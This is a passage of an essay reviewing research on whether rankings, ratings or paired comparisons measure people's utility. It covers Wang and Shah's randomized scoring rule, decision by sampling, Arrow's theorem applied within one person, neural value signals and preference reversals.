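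This result raises doubts about Schwartz's choice of method, though it comes from one survey and Louviere helped to develop best-worst scaling. Best-worst scores are also ipsative here, because each answer adds a point to one value and takes a point from another. This builds some of the conflict between values into the scores, but with ten value types the effect is an average correlation of only −0.11.

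### A rule that beats every ranking

Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that keeping only each person's order and discarding the scores loses useful information, even when we can't tell a generous rater from an enthusiastic one. They make the same assumption as the invariance argument, that each rater turns an item's true worth into a score by some increasing function. The function can differ between raters, nobody else knows it, and an adversary may even choose it to make the scores as unhelpful as possible.

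In the simplest case there are two papers and two reviewers, and a coin toss decides who reads which. Each reviewer scores one paper. Neither has anything to rank, so anyone who relies on rankings can only guess which paper is better and will be right half the time. The scores seem equally useless, because one reviewer may give everything at least 0.6 out of 1 while the other never goes above 0.4. The paper with the higher score would then always be the one the first reviewer read.

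Wang and Shah's solution is to favour the paper with the higher score, but not always. If the gap between the scores is d, they pick the higher-scored paper with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2

where w can be any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One such function is w(d) = d/(1 + d). A gap of 1 then gives the higher-scored paper a 75 per cent chance of being picked, and a gap of 7 gives it about 94 per cent.

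In their example, paper A is worth 4 and paper B is worth 7. The first reviewer would score them 1 and 5, and the second would score them 6 and 8. If the first reviewer reads A and the second reads B, the scores are 1 and 8. B is ahead by 7, so the rule correctly picks B with probability 15/16. If they swap papers, A gets 6 and B gets 5. The worse paper now has the higher score, so the rule picks B with probability only 1/4. The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right with probability (15/16 + 1/4)/2, or about 59 per cent.

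The proof that this works for any pair of increasing functions is short. Call the worth of the better paper b and that of the other a, and let f₁ and f₂ be the reviewers' functions. The better paper's lead is f₁(b) − f₂(a) under one assignment and f₂(b) − f₁(a) under the other, where a negative lead means that it is behind. The sum of the two leads can be rearranged as

[f₁(b) − f₁(a)] + [f₂(b) − f₂(a)]

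Both brackets are positive, because each reviewer would give the better paper a higher score than the worse one. In the example, the leads of 7 and −1 add up to 6, as do the brackets, 4 and 2. The better paper therefore can't be behind under both assignments, and if it is behind under one, it is ahead by more under the other. Since the rule is more likely to follow the higher score when the gap is larger, it gains more when the higher score is right than it loses when the higher score is wrong. Its average chance of success is therefore above one half.

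No fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing, so the choice must involve chance. Someone who always picks the higher-scored paper will be right only half the time if one reviewer scores everything higher than the other. A fixed rule that sometimes picks the lower-scored paper does no better in the worst case, because the adversary can make the two reviewers agree completely and choose scores for which the rule gives the wrong answer under at least one of the two assignments.

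Adding reviewers doesn't remove the difficulty. If half of a large group scores one paper and half scores the other, a single reviewer with a huge bias can determine which paper has the higher mean. Wang and Shah's method for large groups always beats guessing. It pairs each score for one paper with a score for the other, applies their rule to every pair, and takes a majority vote.

The result extends to cases where rankings do contain information. Each reviewer scores two items from a longer list, and the aim is to order the whole list. The method starts with an order that agrees with all the reviewers' comparisons, then uses the same rule to order some neighbouring items that the comparisons leave undecided. If every order is initially equally likely to be the true one, this recovers the complete order more often than any method that uses only the rankings.

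### How much the scores add

The guaranteed advantage can be tiny. Suppose two papers differ in worth by half a point, and one reviewer reports true worth while the other adds 100. The better paper leads by 100.5 or trails by 99.5, depending on which reviewer scores it, and the rule above picks it about 50.002 per cent of the time. Wang and Shah leave open how the size of the advantage depends on the reviewers' functions.

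The longer version of *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) simulates milder cases, with the worth of two papers drawn at random between 0 and 1. When one reviewer added a full point to every score, the rule made about 9 per cent fewer errors than guessing, so it was wrong about 45 per cent of the time instead of 50. When both reviewers reported true worth, it made 25 per cent fewer errors than guessing, but picking the higher score would have been right every time. Protection against the worst case therefore sacrifices a lot of accuracy when the reviewers are reliable. The gain over guessing also shrinks with long lists, because the method only swaps neighbours.

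*Online Ordinal Problems* (2022) proves a related limit for tasks in which items arrive one at a time and only their ranking matters, such as hiring the best of a series of applicants. If scores can take enough different values, then for some ways of generating them, the best rule that uses scores does hardly better than the best rule that uses only rankings.

Wang and Shah's theorem does not recover a cardinal utility either. We could replace the true worths of 4 and 7 with their cubes, 64 and 343, and have each reviewer take the cube root before scoring. Every score would be the same as before, so we can't tell from the scores which spacing is correct, though they do add evidence about order.

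The theorem also assumes one true order for both reviewers to judge. This may be reasonable for the quality of conference papers, but two customers who disagree about curry and pizza may simply have different tastes, in which case there is no shared order to recover from their scores.

### Noisy scores and noisy comparisons

Wang and Shah assume that people's scores agree with the rankings they would have given. They think this is reasonable for careful work such as reviewing papers, but not for quick online tasks. Shah had already tested such tasks with Parekh and other colleagues in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). A common argument for rating is that asking for scores loses nothing, because a researcher can always turn scores into a ranking. Shah, Parekh and colleagues object that this holds only if people make the same errors when scoring as when comparing.

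They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers on each. Five of the tasks had right answers, such as the area of a circle or the distance between two cities, and the other two asked for opinions about advertising taglines and search results. Some workers gave each item a number, and others compared items in pairs. The table's figures come from a later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). For the two opinion tasks, an "error" is a disagreement between workers.

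| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring, after conversion to order | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
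| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster in every task and more accurate in all but one. But a score can show how far apart two items are, while a comparison shows only which one seems better. To weigh precision against noise, Shah and colleagues model a score as the item's true worth plus random error with standard deviation σ_c. In their model of a comparison, the worker sees the difference between two items' true worth plus random error with standard deviation σ, and reports only which item seems better.

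Suppose workers make n judgements about d items, spread evenly. With scores, the average squared error in an item's estimated worth is σ_c²·d/n. For example, 200 scores for ten items give 20 scores each, and averaging them divides the variance of the noise by 20. With comparisons, the squared error in the worst case is also proportional to d/n, but multiplied by σ² and by a further factor that lies somewhere between two bounds, b_low and b_high. These depend on the noise and on how widely the items' true worth can vary. So

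- comparing is better if b_high·σ² < σ_c²;
- scoring is better if b_low·σ² > σ_c².

Neither condition contains n or d, so whether scores do better depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, not on the length of the list or the amount of data.

The bounds are far apart. With the constants in the 2014 paper, comparing is certain to be better only if the error in a score is at least nine times the error in a comparison, and scoring only if the error in a comparison is at least seventy times the error in a score. Most real tasks probably fall in between, where the theorem doesn't establish which method is better.

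The researchers therefore also tried both methods on three of the tasks, estimating the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of judgement had been about equally noisy, scores gave the smaller error, but the difference was too small to mean much (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

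Shah and colleagues recommend first trying both methods on a few questions with known answers, to see which is less noisy. This works for questions such as the distance between two cities, but preferences have no known answers, so a researcher can only check whether people give the same answers when asked again or agree with one another.

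## The case that neither measures a utility

Some researchers doubt that people attach any worth to an item before being asked about it, though defenders of ranking and rating mostly assume that they do and argue over which method distorts that worth less. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found that people often chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. They suggested that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, whereas a choice has no such starting point. The psychologists later argued that people construct preferences when asked for them, rather than recalling ones they already have.

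For Maria, this could mean that she has no number for soup in her head or, more strongly, that no set of numbers would fit all her answers. The difference matters because most economists never claimed that the number was in her head. Milton Friedman compared people who maximise utility to a skilled billiards player who makes his shots as if he had mastered geometry. An economist who takes this view can accept that Maria computes nothing, as long as her answers are consistent enough for a utility to represent them.

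### From stored values to bare comparisons

*Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) places theories of choice on a spectrum. At one end are "value-first" theories, such as expected utility theory, in which the brain works out a value for each option separately and picks the option with the highest value. In these theories, if someone prefers a banana to a sandwich, offering her an apple as well can't change that preference.

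In intermediate theories, people compute values that depend on the other options. Parducci's range-frequency model is one of these, since a person needs a scale to judge how far along the range an item lies.

"Comparison-only" theories, at the other end, don't use a scale. Vlaev and colleagues liken the mind on this view to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier of two objects but doesn't show what either one weighs.

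Several experiments count against the view that people already have values and report them when asked. In one, people chose from four amounts to say what a 50 per cent chance of winning £200 was worth to them. When the options were £40, £50, £60 and £70, the most popular answer was £60. When they were £90, £100, £110 and £120, it was £100. These results could not both occur if everyone had a fixed value for the gamble and picked the nearest figure, even if the values differed from person to person. The first result requires more people to have values near £60 than above that range, and the second requires more people to have values near £100 than below that range.

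In another experiment, people paid to avoid electric shocks. They offered more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks in the block were weak than when the others were strong. They also offered about twice as much when they had 80p to spend on each trial as when they had 40p.

Theories in the middle of the spectrum can explain these results as well as comparison-only theories can. Stable answers don't show which kind of theory is right either, since Maria will always give soup the same score if she always compares it with the same few lunches. Vlaev and colleagues list as an open question what evidence could distinguish comparison with values from comparison without them.

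### Counting wins

The best-developed comparison-only theory is decision by sampling, which Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006. In this theory, a person judges an amount by comparing it with a few others, some from memory and some from what is in front of her, and noting only which is larger each time. Her judgement is the proportion of comparisons in which the amount she is judging is larger.

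Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give the example of a woman who judges her income by comparing it with two lower incomes and six higher ones that come to mind. Hers is higher in two of the eight comparisons, so its subjective value is 0.25. Parducci's frequency term gives the same value, since her income ranks third from the bottom of nine and (3 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.25. Decision by sampling is in effect the range-frequency model without the range term, applied to items that the person remembers as well as those she sees.

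Suppose one person has in mind ten mostly small sums: £5, £10, £20, £40, £80, £120, £150, £300, £600 and £950. Another has in mind ten mostly large ones: £50, £150, £400, £700, £800, £850, £910, £930, £950 and £980. They would judge four prizes as follows.

| Prize | Value among mostly small sums | Value among mostly large sums |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| £200 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| £900 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
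| £1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the first person, an extra £100 adds 0.2 to the value of a £100 prize but only 0.1 to the value of a £900 prize. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility and usually attribute it to the shape of a person's utility function. Under decision by sampling, it arises because people come across small sums more often than large ones. For the second person the pattern is reversed, and the extra £100 adds 0.1 to the value of the £100 prize and 0.4 to the value of the £900 prize.

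Both people still prefer more money to less, so the theory leaves an ordinal utility for money intact, but it removes any fixed spacing between utility levels.

The theory has done badly in a direct test. Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin, in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, gave people 60 choices between gambles, with mostly low sums for some and mostly high sums for others. Everyone then faced the same six choices, such as a 60 per cent chance of $4.00 or a 77 per cent chance of $3.20. Under the theory, people who had just seen mostly low sums should take the riskier option more often. Among the 728 participants analysed, that group took it 45.2 per cent of the time and the other group 44.2 per cent. The data favoured no effect by about twelve to one. Stewart's research group had already withdrawn a claim to have found the effect, after discovering that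 its statistical method couldn't reliably recover the quantities it was meant to estimate.

People might draw their comparisons from long-term memory, in which case seeing unusual sums for an hour would make little difference. That would rescue the theory, but it would also mean that people's values are much more stable than the theory first suggested.

The same experiment produced a large effect that nobody had included in the calculations. Half the participants read that the options were gambles, and half that they were online jobs whose employers might refuse to pay. Among people new to such work, about 60 per cent of choices were for the riskier job, but fewer than 30 per cent were for the riskier gamble with the same odds and payoff. The participants seem to have constructed their preferences on the spot. But Forsgren and colleagues point out that they may have thought careful work would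 improve their chances of being paid, in which case the job and the gamble weren't equivalent.

### Arrow's theorem within one person

Decision by sampling deals most easily with a single attribute, such as money. Walasek and Brown think the greater difficulty for utility comes from things that are good in several ways. They imagine a university choosing between two lecturers. One has an h-index (a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. A university that cares about both research and teaching needs to know whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. Walasek and Brown say there is no general scale of academic quality that would settle this, and they call the values incommensurable. They think people face the same problem when choosing flats, cameras or jobs.

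If nothing determines how much of one value makes up for a loss in another, knowing how far apart the options are on each value doesn't help a person combine them. She can use only the order of the options on each value. She then has to merge several rankings into one, which is the problem Kenneth Arrow studied for voters in 1950.

Arrow looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. He required that the group rank A above B if everyone does, that the group's order of A and B depend only on how individuals order those two, and that no single voter always get their way. He proved that no rule can meet all these requirements. Walasek and Brown, following earlier writers, replaced the voters with attributes.

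Suppose flat A ranks first for location, second for size and third for rent. Flat B ranks first for rent, second for location and third for size, and flat C ranks first for size, second for rent and third for location. Someone who prefers whichever of two flats is better on more attributes will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Adding up the ranks avoids such cycles but creates another problem. Here the flat with the lowest total wins.

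| Flat | Location | Size | Rent | Light | Parking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

A's ranks add up to 8 and C's to 9, so A wins with the lower total. But if someone else rents B, C moves up to second place for location and size, and its total falls to 7 while A's remains 8, so C wins. B was worse than A in every respect, yet its presence on the list put A ahead of C. Walasek and Brown work through a similar case with seven attributes and conclude that anyone who relies on ranks will inevitably reverse some preferences.

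That conclusion is too strong. Arrow ruled out dictators to be fair to voters, but a person choosing between options has no such reason to stop one attribute from deciding. Someone who always takes the cheapest flat, and considers location only to break ties, has a complete and transitive order, and adding or removing other flats doesn't change how any two compare. Walasek and Brown would ask why rent should come first, since they think no higher value could put it there, and they expect different values to take priority on different occasions. But most respondents in Jacoby's survey ordered five political values consistently, so some people seem to have settled priorities, wherever they come from.

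The psychologist Jonathan Baron rejects the premise that values are incommensurable. He gives the example of a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. She would accept it without hesitation, he argues, so she must be able to weigh the infection against the risk of miscarriage. Walasek and Brown reply that people can make such choices systematically without a common scale. For example, a woman who ignores tiny risks would also accept the treatment. The two explanations differ in harder cases, where someone who weighs the two will accept a greater risk of miscarriage if the infection is more dangerous, but someone with a fixed cutoff won't.

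There is some direct evidence that people find certain comparisons impossible. Walasek and Brown describe experiments by Deparis and colleagues in which people compared flats that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. When people could answer "cannot compare", they did so almost 20 per cent of the time, mostly in cases where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. So if Maria gives two lunches the same score, it may be because she can't compare them.

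### Value signals in the brain

Many neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes choices, think that the common scale exists and that they can observe it. Activity in several brain regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex, rises and falls with how much a person or a monkey values things as different as juice, money and attractive faces.

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, object that a neural signal can correlate with value without encoding it. A valuable reward also attracts attention, raises arousal and makes an animal move more vigorously, so a neuron that tracks any of these will appear to track value. In an influential early experiment on monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These responses look more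 like a record of which reward the monkey preferred than of what each was worth, although some later studies found responses that changed less with the alternative.

A proof by Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, strengthens the objection. Suppose one gamble offers a chance p₁ of winning R₁, and another a chance p₂ of winning R₂. Someone who maximises expected value picks the first if p₁R₁ > p₂R₂. Let P be the average of the two probabilities and p half the difference between them, so that p₁ = P + p and p₂ = P − p. Define R and r for the prizes in the same way. The condition becomes

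(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r)

which simplifies to

p/P > −r/R

Suppose one gamble has the higher probability of winning and another has the larger prize. The first has the higher expected value exactly when the probabilities differ by more than the prizes do, with each difference divided by the average of the two values. A person can therefore choose the gamble that is better on whichever attribute has the larger relative difference. For example, a 60 per cent chance of £50 and a 40 per cent chance of £80 differ in probability by 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent, and in prize by 30/65, or 46 per cent, so the person chooses the £80 gamble. This is the gamble with the higher expected value, £32 rather than £30, but the person did not need to calculate either figure to choose it.

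Piantadosi and Hayden simulated many such choices. The difference between the gambles on the deciding attribute correlated at 0.83 with the difference in their expected values. A researcher who recorded a brain signal of the difference on that attribute could easily mistake it for a signal of the difference in expected value.

The proof covers choices between two options, and Piantadosi and Hayden leave open whether it extends to three or more. For options with many attributes, their method adds up the differences across attributes, which requires a common scale of the kind that Walasek and Brown deny. A person who followed the simple rule would make the same choices as an expected-value maximiser, so an economist could still represent her choices with a utility. The proof undermines the inference from a brain signal to a stored value, but it gives no reason to doubt that people's choices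 fit a utility.

Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain often learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose an animal can take four actions, which yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some learning algorithms strengthen whichever action turns out better than expected, and may end up giving the actions weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then gets as much juice as it can, but the weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

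People sometimes behave as if they had learned this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to choose the less punishing one. It had been the better option in its own pair, but it was worth less than the less rewarding one, which sometimes brought a reward.

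In *Efficiently irrational*, Glimcher defends the idea of a value signal in the brain. He describes an experiment in which researchers used a strategic game to vary the value of an action to monkeys while holding constant how often they chose it. Neurons in the parietal cortex responded to the change in value. When the researchers instead held the value constant and varied how often the monkeys chose the action, the neurons' firing rate stayed the same. This answers the objection that such neurons merely reflect the coming choice, though not every objection about attention. In people, activity in two brain regions fell as a reward was delayed further, along the same curve as the value implied by each person's choices.

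Glimcher accepts that the signal changes with the options on offer. His explanation is that precision takes energy, so the brain should use its limited range of firing rates for the values it is likely to meet. Divisive normalisation does roughly this by dividing the input for each option by a constant plus a weighted sum of all the inputs. If the constant and the weights are all 1, two options with inputs of 4 and 2 produce signals of 4/7 and 2/7. If an option with an input of 10 joins them, their signals fall to 4/17 and 2/17. Their order is the same, but the gap has shrunk from 0.29 to 0.12, so random noise will reverse the order more often.

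In one experiment, people spent 300 trials bidding on only the ten snacks they had valued most or only the ten they had valued least. When all 30 snacks came back, those who had been bidding on the best ones bid too little and the others bid too much. The effect wore off after about 45 trials. Glimcher's account predicts this, but it also puts him in the middle of the spectrum because the value signal he describes already depends on comparison. Hayden and Niv ask where the inputs to such a comparison come from, if not from an earlier signal of what each option is worth on its own.

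They propose a stricter test. A neuron that encodes value should respond to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice, combined in a way the animal has never seen, as it does to a single offer of 0.2 millilitres. They knew of nobody who had tried this. Even a clear positive result would not show whether people use the signal when they rate something on a 1-to-7 scale.

### A fixed utility and a changing rule

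A different defence of utility starts from people's inconsistent answers. In *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) asked some students to rate the attractiveness of gambles from 0 to 80 and others to state the most they would pay to play them. The first group rated a 94 per cent chance of $3.00 above a 5 per cent chance of $56.70, with averages of 55 and 42. The second group priced them in the opposite order, at an average of $2.03 and $3.12.

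Their explanation is that people attach the same subjective values to odds and prizes in both tasks but combine them differently. A rating depends on c·s + u and a price on s·u, where s is the subjective probability of winning, u is the utility of the prize, and c is a constant that puts s and u on the same scale. Suppose c is 50, and compare a likely small prize (s = 0.9, u = 3) with an unlikely large one (s = 0.1, u = 40). The sums are 48 and 45, so the likely prize gets the higher rating. The products are 2.7 and 4, so the unlikely prize gets the higher price, even though s and u are the same in both tasks.

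This claim is bolder than the invariance argument for ranking, which allows only the last step, from an overall impression to a response, to vary. It also gives a testable prediction. The logarithm of s·u is log s + log u, so the scores for odds and prizes that add up to reproduce the order of people's prices should be the logarithms of the scores that reproduce the order of their ratings. A rival theory holds that people just give prizes more weight when they answer in money, which would make the two sets of scores fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. The plot curved in the direction Mellers and colleagues had predicted.

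*Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making* (Mellers, Chang and colleagues, 1992) found that participants still ordered gambles differently between tasks even when they could earn money by ranking them identically. *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences* (Mellers, Weber and colleagues, 1995) extended the idea to choices and ratings of apartments. It allows either the rule or the weights to change with the task, but maintains that the utilities stay the same and have a meaning beyond the task that produced them.

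This gives the theorist too much freedom. When Mellers and colleagues added gambles with zero prizes and losses, the order of the ratings changed too, and they inferred that more people had begun to multiply. So the rule can depend on the items as well as on the question. If a researcher may choose a new rule whenever the old one fails, a fixed utility can be made to fit almost anything. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise a related habit in welfare economics, where a person's inconsistent choices are treated as if a consistent chooser lay behind them.

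### Telling a stable utility from none

If Maria's answers change with the question, she may have a fixed utility that she reports in different ways, or she may have no utility at all. To test this, researchers could estimate her utilities from one task, specify in advance how she combines them in a second task, and predict her answers there. If they had to estimate new utilities for each task, the claim that she uses the same ones throughout would not help predict her answers.

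Even a successful prediction wouldn't rule out decision by sampling, because someone who drew on the same memories in both tasks would arrive at the same proportions in both, and these would behave just like fixed utilities. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change what people have recently seen. Decision by sampling predicts that this will change the spacing between the items, and possibly people's choices, whereas a fixed utility predicts that the spacing will stay the same once we allow for any change in how people use the response scale.

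Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum included such a change by showing some students mostly gambles with low expected values and others mostly gambles with high ones. Students who saw mostly low-value gambles rated the 36 gambles common to both groups about ten points higher, but the order of those gambles and their buying prices hardly changed. Together with the failure of the sampling theory's prediction in the later test, this suggests that people bring something fairly stable to gambles for money. Money may be the easiest case, though, because adults have handled it for years and more is always better. People's offers to avoid electric shocks were much less stable.

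Hayden and Niv raise a problem that experiments of this kind can't solve. We can find out what someone values only from what she does or says, so we have no independent standard for checking a supposed utility. We can't distinguish a utility that always matches her preferences from the preferences themselves, and if it sometimes differs from them, we need another reason to call it her utility.

Researchers may not need to settle this, because they can build a scale that the person lacks. People can reliably distinguish about 100 levels of loudness when they compare tones two at a time, and a scale built from those comparisons predicts which of two tones they will call louder. Vlaev and colleagues suggest constructing scales for health in the same way. Such a scale would be a utility in Friedman's sense, as long as people's comparisons don't change with the other items on the list.

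## Does rank order survive a change of items or of question?

The invariance argument for ranking assumes that each item has one worth to a person and that her answers always rise with it. If so, adding items to the list may shift her scores for the old ones but shouldn't change their order. Asking about the same two items in a different way shouldn't change which one comes out ahead, either. Psychologists call such a change in order a preference reversal, and they have produced reversals both by changing the question and by changing the items.

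### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In their first experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a P bet, which was likely to win a modest sum, and a $ bet, which was less likely to win but could win much more. For example, one P bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while one $ bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average. The students chose a bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Pricing is a form of rating, since each bet gets its own score in dollars.

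The students chose the P bet about half the time but gave it the higher price only 12 per cent of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Real money and repeated questions didn't remove the effect. Fourteen students played for cash and answered each question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. The usual reversal still made up 32 per cent of their final answers, and the opposite one 5 per cent. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times. He had priced the first bet at 400 points each time, the most it could pay, but the second at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied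 with his bids and choices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

In another of the 1971 experiments, which used 49 pairs of bets, people chose the P bet more often when the $ bet threatened a larger loss, but the size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. The size of the $ bet's prize affected their prices but not their choices. So people seem to weight the same features differently when choosing than when pricing. Choices and valuations can also conflict outside gambling. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people mostly chose the sooner of two payments but on average put a higher present value on the later one.

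### How much random error can explain

If people make mistakes, a group can choose one bet more often but price the other higher more often, even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer the P bet and the rest strongly prefer the $ bet. Choosing is easier than pricing, so everyone chooses the bet they prefer 95 per cent of the time. People with the strong preference also price the $ bet higher 95 per cent of the time, but people with the slight preference price the P bet higher only 55 per cent of the time. Overall, people choose the P bet 59 per cent of the time but price it higher only 35 per cent of the time.

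O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out which combinations of choices and valuations stable preferences allow. They then checked 323 earlier experiments and found that, even under their strictest assumptions about error, only 20 per cent differed significantly from what stable preferences could produce.

They got a different result from newer data that linked each person's choices to their valuations. They rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of the 84 groups into which they divided the data, but choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half the groups and less cautious in the rest. The usual pattern held when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, but tended to reverse when the lottery had three outcomes. Some of the rejections may be due to the tests' assumption that preferences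 and errors are normally distributed.

Random error is a poor explanation of Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment. Students who truly preferred the P bet should have priced it higher at least half the time. Only 12 per cent of the prices favoured it, so at most about 23 per cent of the answers could have come from such students. The rest would have come from students who preferred the $ bet but chose the P bet by mistake more than a third of the time. Yet students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and they reported equally strong preferences for the choices they later reversed.

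### Judging options together or alone

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews cases in which preferences reverse depending on whether people see two options side by side or only one of them. In one study, people imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. They said what salary they would pay candidates who differed in experience and in grade point average (out of 5 at their university).

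| Candidate | Average offer, both candidates seen | Average offer, one candidate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 70 KY programs written, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 KY programs written, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The question was the same in both conditions, so the reversal must come from what people saw. Hsee and colleagues explain it by how easily people can judge each attribute on its own. A student knows that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent average but not whether 70 programs is a lot. When she sees both candidates, she notices that one has written seven times as many programs as the other and starts to give weight to experience.

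This experiment doesn't strictly contradict the invariance argument, which covers only items that a person judges together. Someone who saw one candidate had nothing to rank. The same explanation also shows why the number of attributes matters. Suppose two applicants to a business school differ only in their test scores, 610 and 590. Someone who knows nothing about the test will give both applicants about the same rating if she sees them separately. If she knows that the average is 600, she'll think one is good and the other bad. She'll see a larger difference if she knows that scores run from 550 to 650 than if she knows that they run from 400 to 800. Her knowledge changes the gap between the applicants, sometimes to nothing, but it never puts the lower score ahead. The order can reverse only if the applicants also differ on a second attribute, and the one with the lower score is better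 on it.

### Two attributes and an exchange rate

*The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement* reports a stricter test, in which the same apartments appeared in both item sets. One set had a narrow range of monthly rents and a wide range of distances from campus, and the other had the reverse. People either rated how attractive the apartments were or chose between them.

Changing either the ranges or the task, while holding the other constant, reversed the order of the same pair of apartments. Twenty-five apartments appeared in all four conditions. The most expensive of these, which was also the closest to campus, moved between the 28th and 80th percentiles of the order, a difference of about 13 places.

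The paper's explanation is that the ranges change how large a difference in rent or distance seems, while the task changes how much each attribute matters. We can put both into one formula. Suppose one apartment costs $100 a month more than another but is ten minutes closer to campus. If a student judges each difference as a share of its range, she prefers the closer apartment when

w_d · 10/D > w_r · 100/R

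Here D is the range of travel times in minutes, R is the range of rents in dollars, and w_d and w_r are the weights she gives to distance and rent. Rearranging gives

(w_d / w_r) · (R / D) > 10

The left-hand side is the number of dollars she will pay to save a minute. Suppose the weights are equal. If rents span $200 and travel times span 40 minutes, she will pay $5 a minute, so she takes the cheaper apartment. If rents span $600 and travel times span 20 minutes, she will pay $30 a minute, so she takes the closer one. A new task can also reverse her preference by changing w_d / w_r. Mellers and colleagues, who defended a fixed utility, proposed that the attribute people consider more important gets more weight in choices than in ratings.

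If the apartments differed only in rent, the cheaper one would stay ahead whatever the range or the weight. With two attributes, the gap on each can stretch or shrink by a different amount, as it did with Ann's and Ben's exam marks, so the invariance argument holds for each attribute but not for their sum.

### Ranges with no effect, or the opposite one

Ranges don't always change people's trade-offs. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, recalls that in 1991 he and Jane Beattie asked people to rate options with two attributes and mostly found no effect of range. The exceptions were attributes such as exam marks, where the range helps people interpret a mark, because 40 points may be good in one class and poor in another. But in 1994 Mellers and Cooke found range effects for an apartment's distance to campus, which means the same thing whatever the other apartments are like.

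Baron's later experiments didn't settle the matter. In one, people rated offers for a CD player or a television that differed in price and travel time. Their ratings implied that an hour was worth nearly the same whether the range of prices was narrow ($44) or wide ($46). But the size of the prices mattered. When Baron asked people how much extra they would pay to cut an hour from the journey, the average answer was about $16 when the item was a $90 CD player and $29 when it was a $270 television.

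In another experiment, the range did affect ratings. People who rated four offers on a screen favoured the cheaper of two offers when prices varied little and the closer one when prices varied a lot. When they compared the same two offers directly, the range had no significant effect, although the screen also showed another pair. Baron suggests that people who have given a very cheap offer a high rating feel obliged to mark down the others, whereas in a direct comparison they just look at the two offers. This result supports paired comparison over rating. Baron had been looking for a reliable way to measure trade-offs and became "more pessimistic" about ratings.

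In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,600 participants to rank all four work contracts in a set, knowing that they might have to carry one out. Two contracts were the same for everyone. One paid £2.20 for counting symbols in nine images, and the other paid £2.70 for twelve. The remaining two widened either the range of pay, from £0.10 to £4.80, or the range of work, from one image to twenty.

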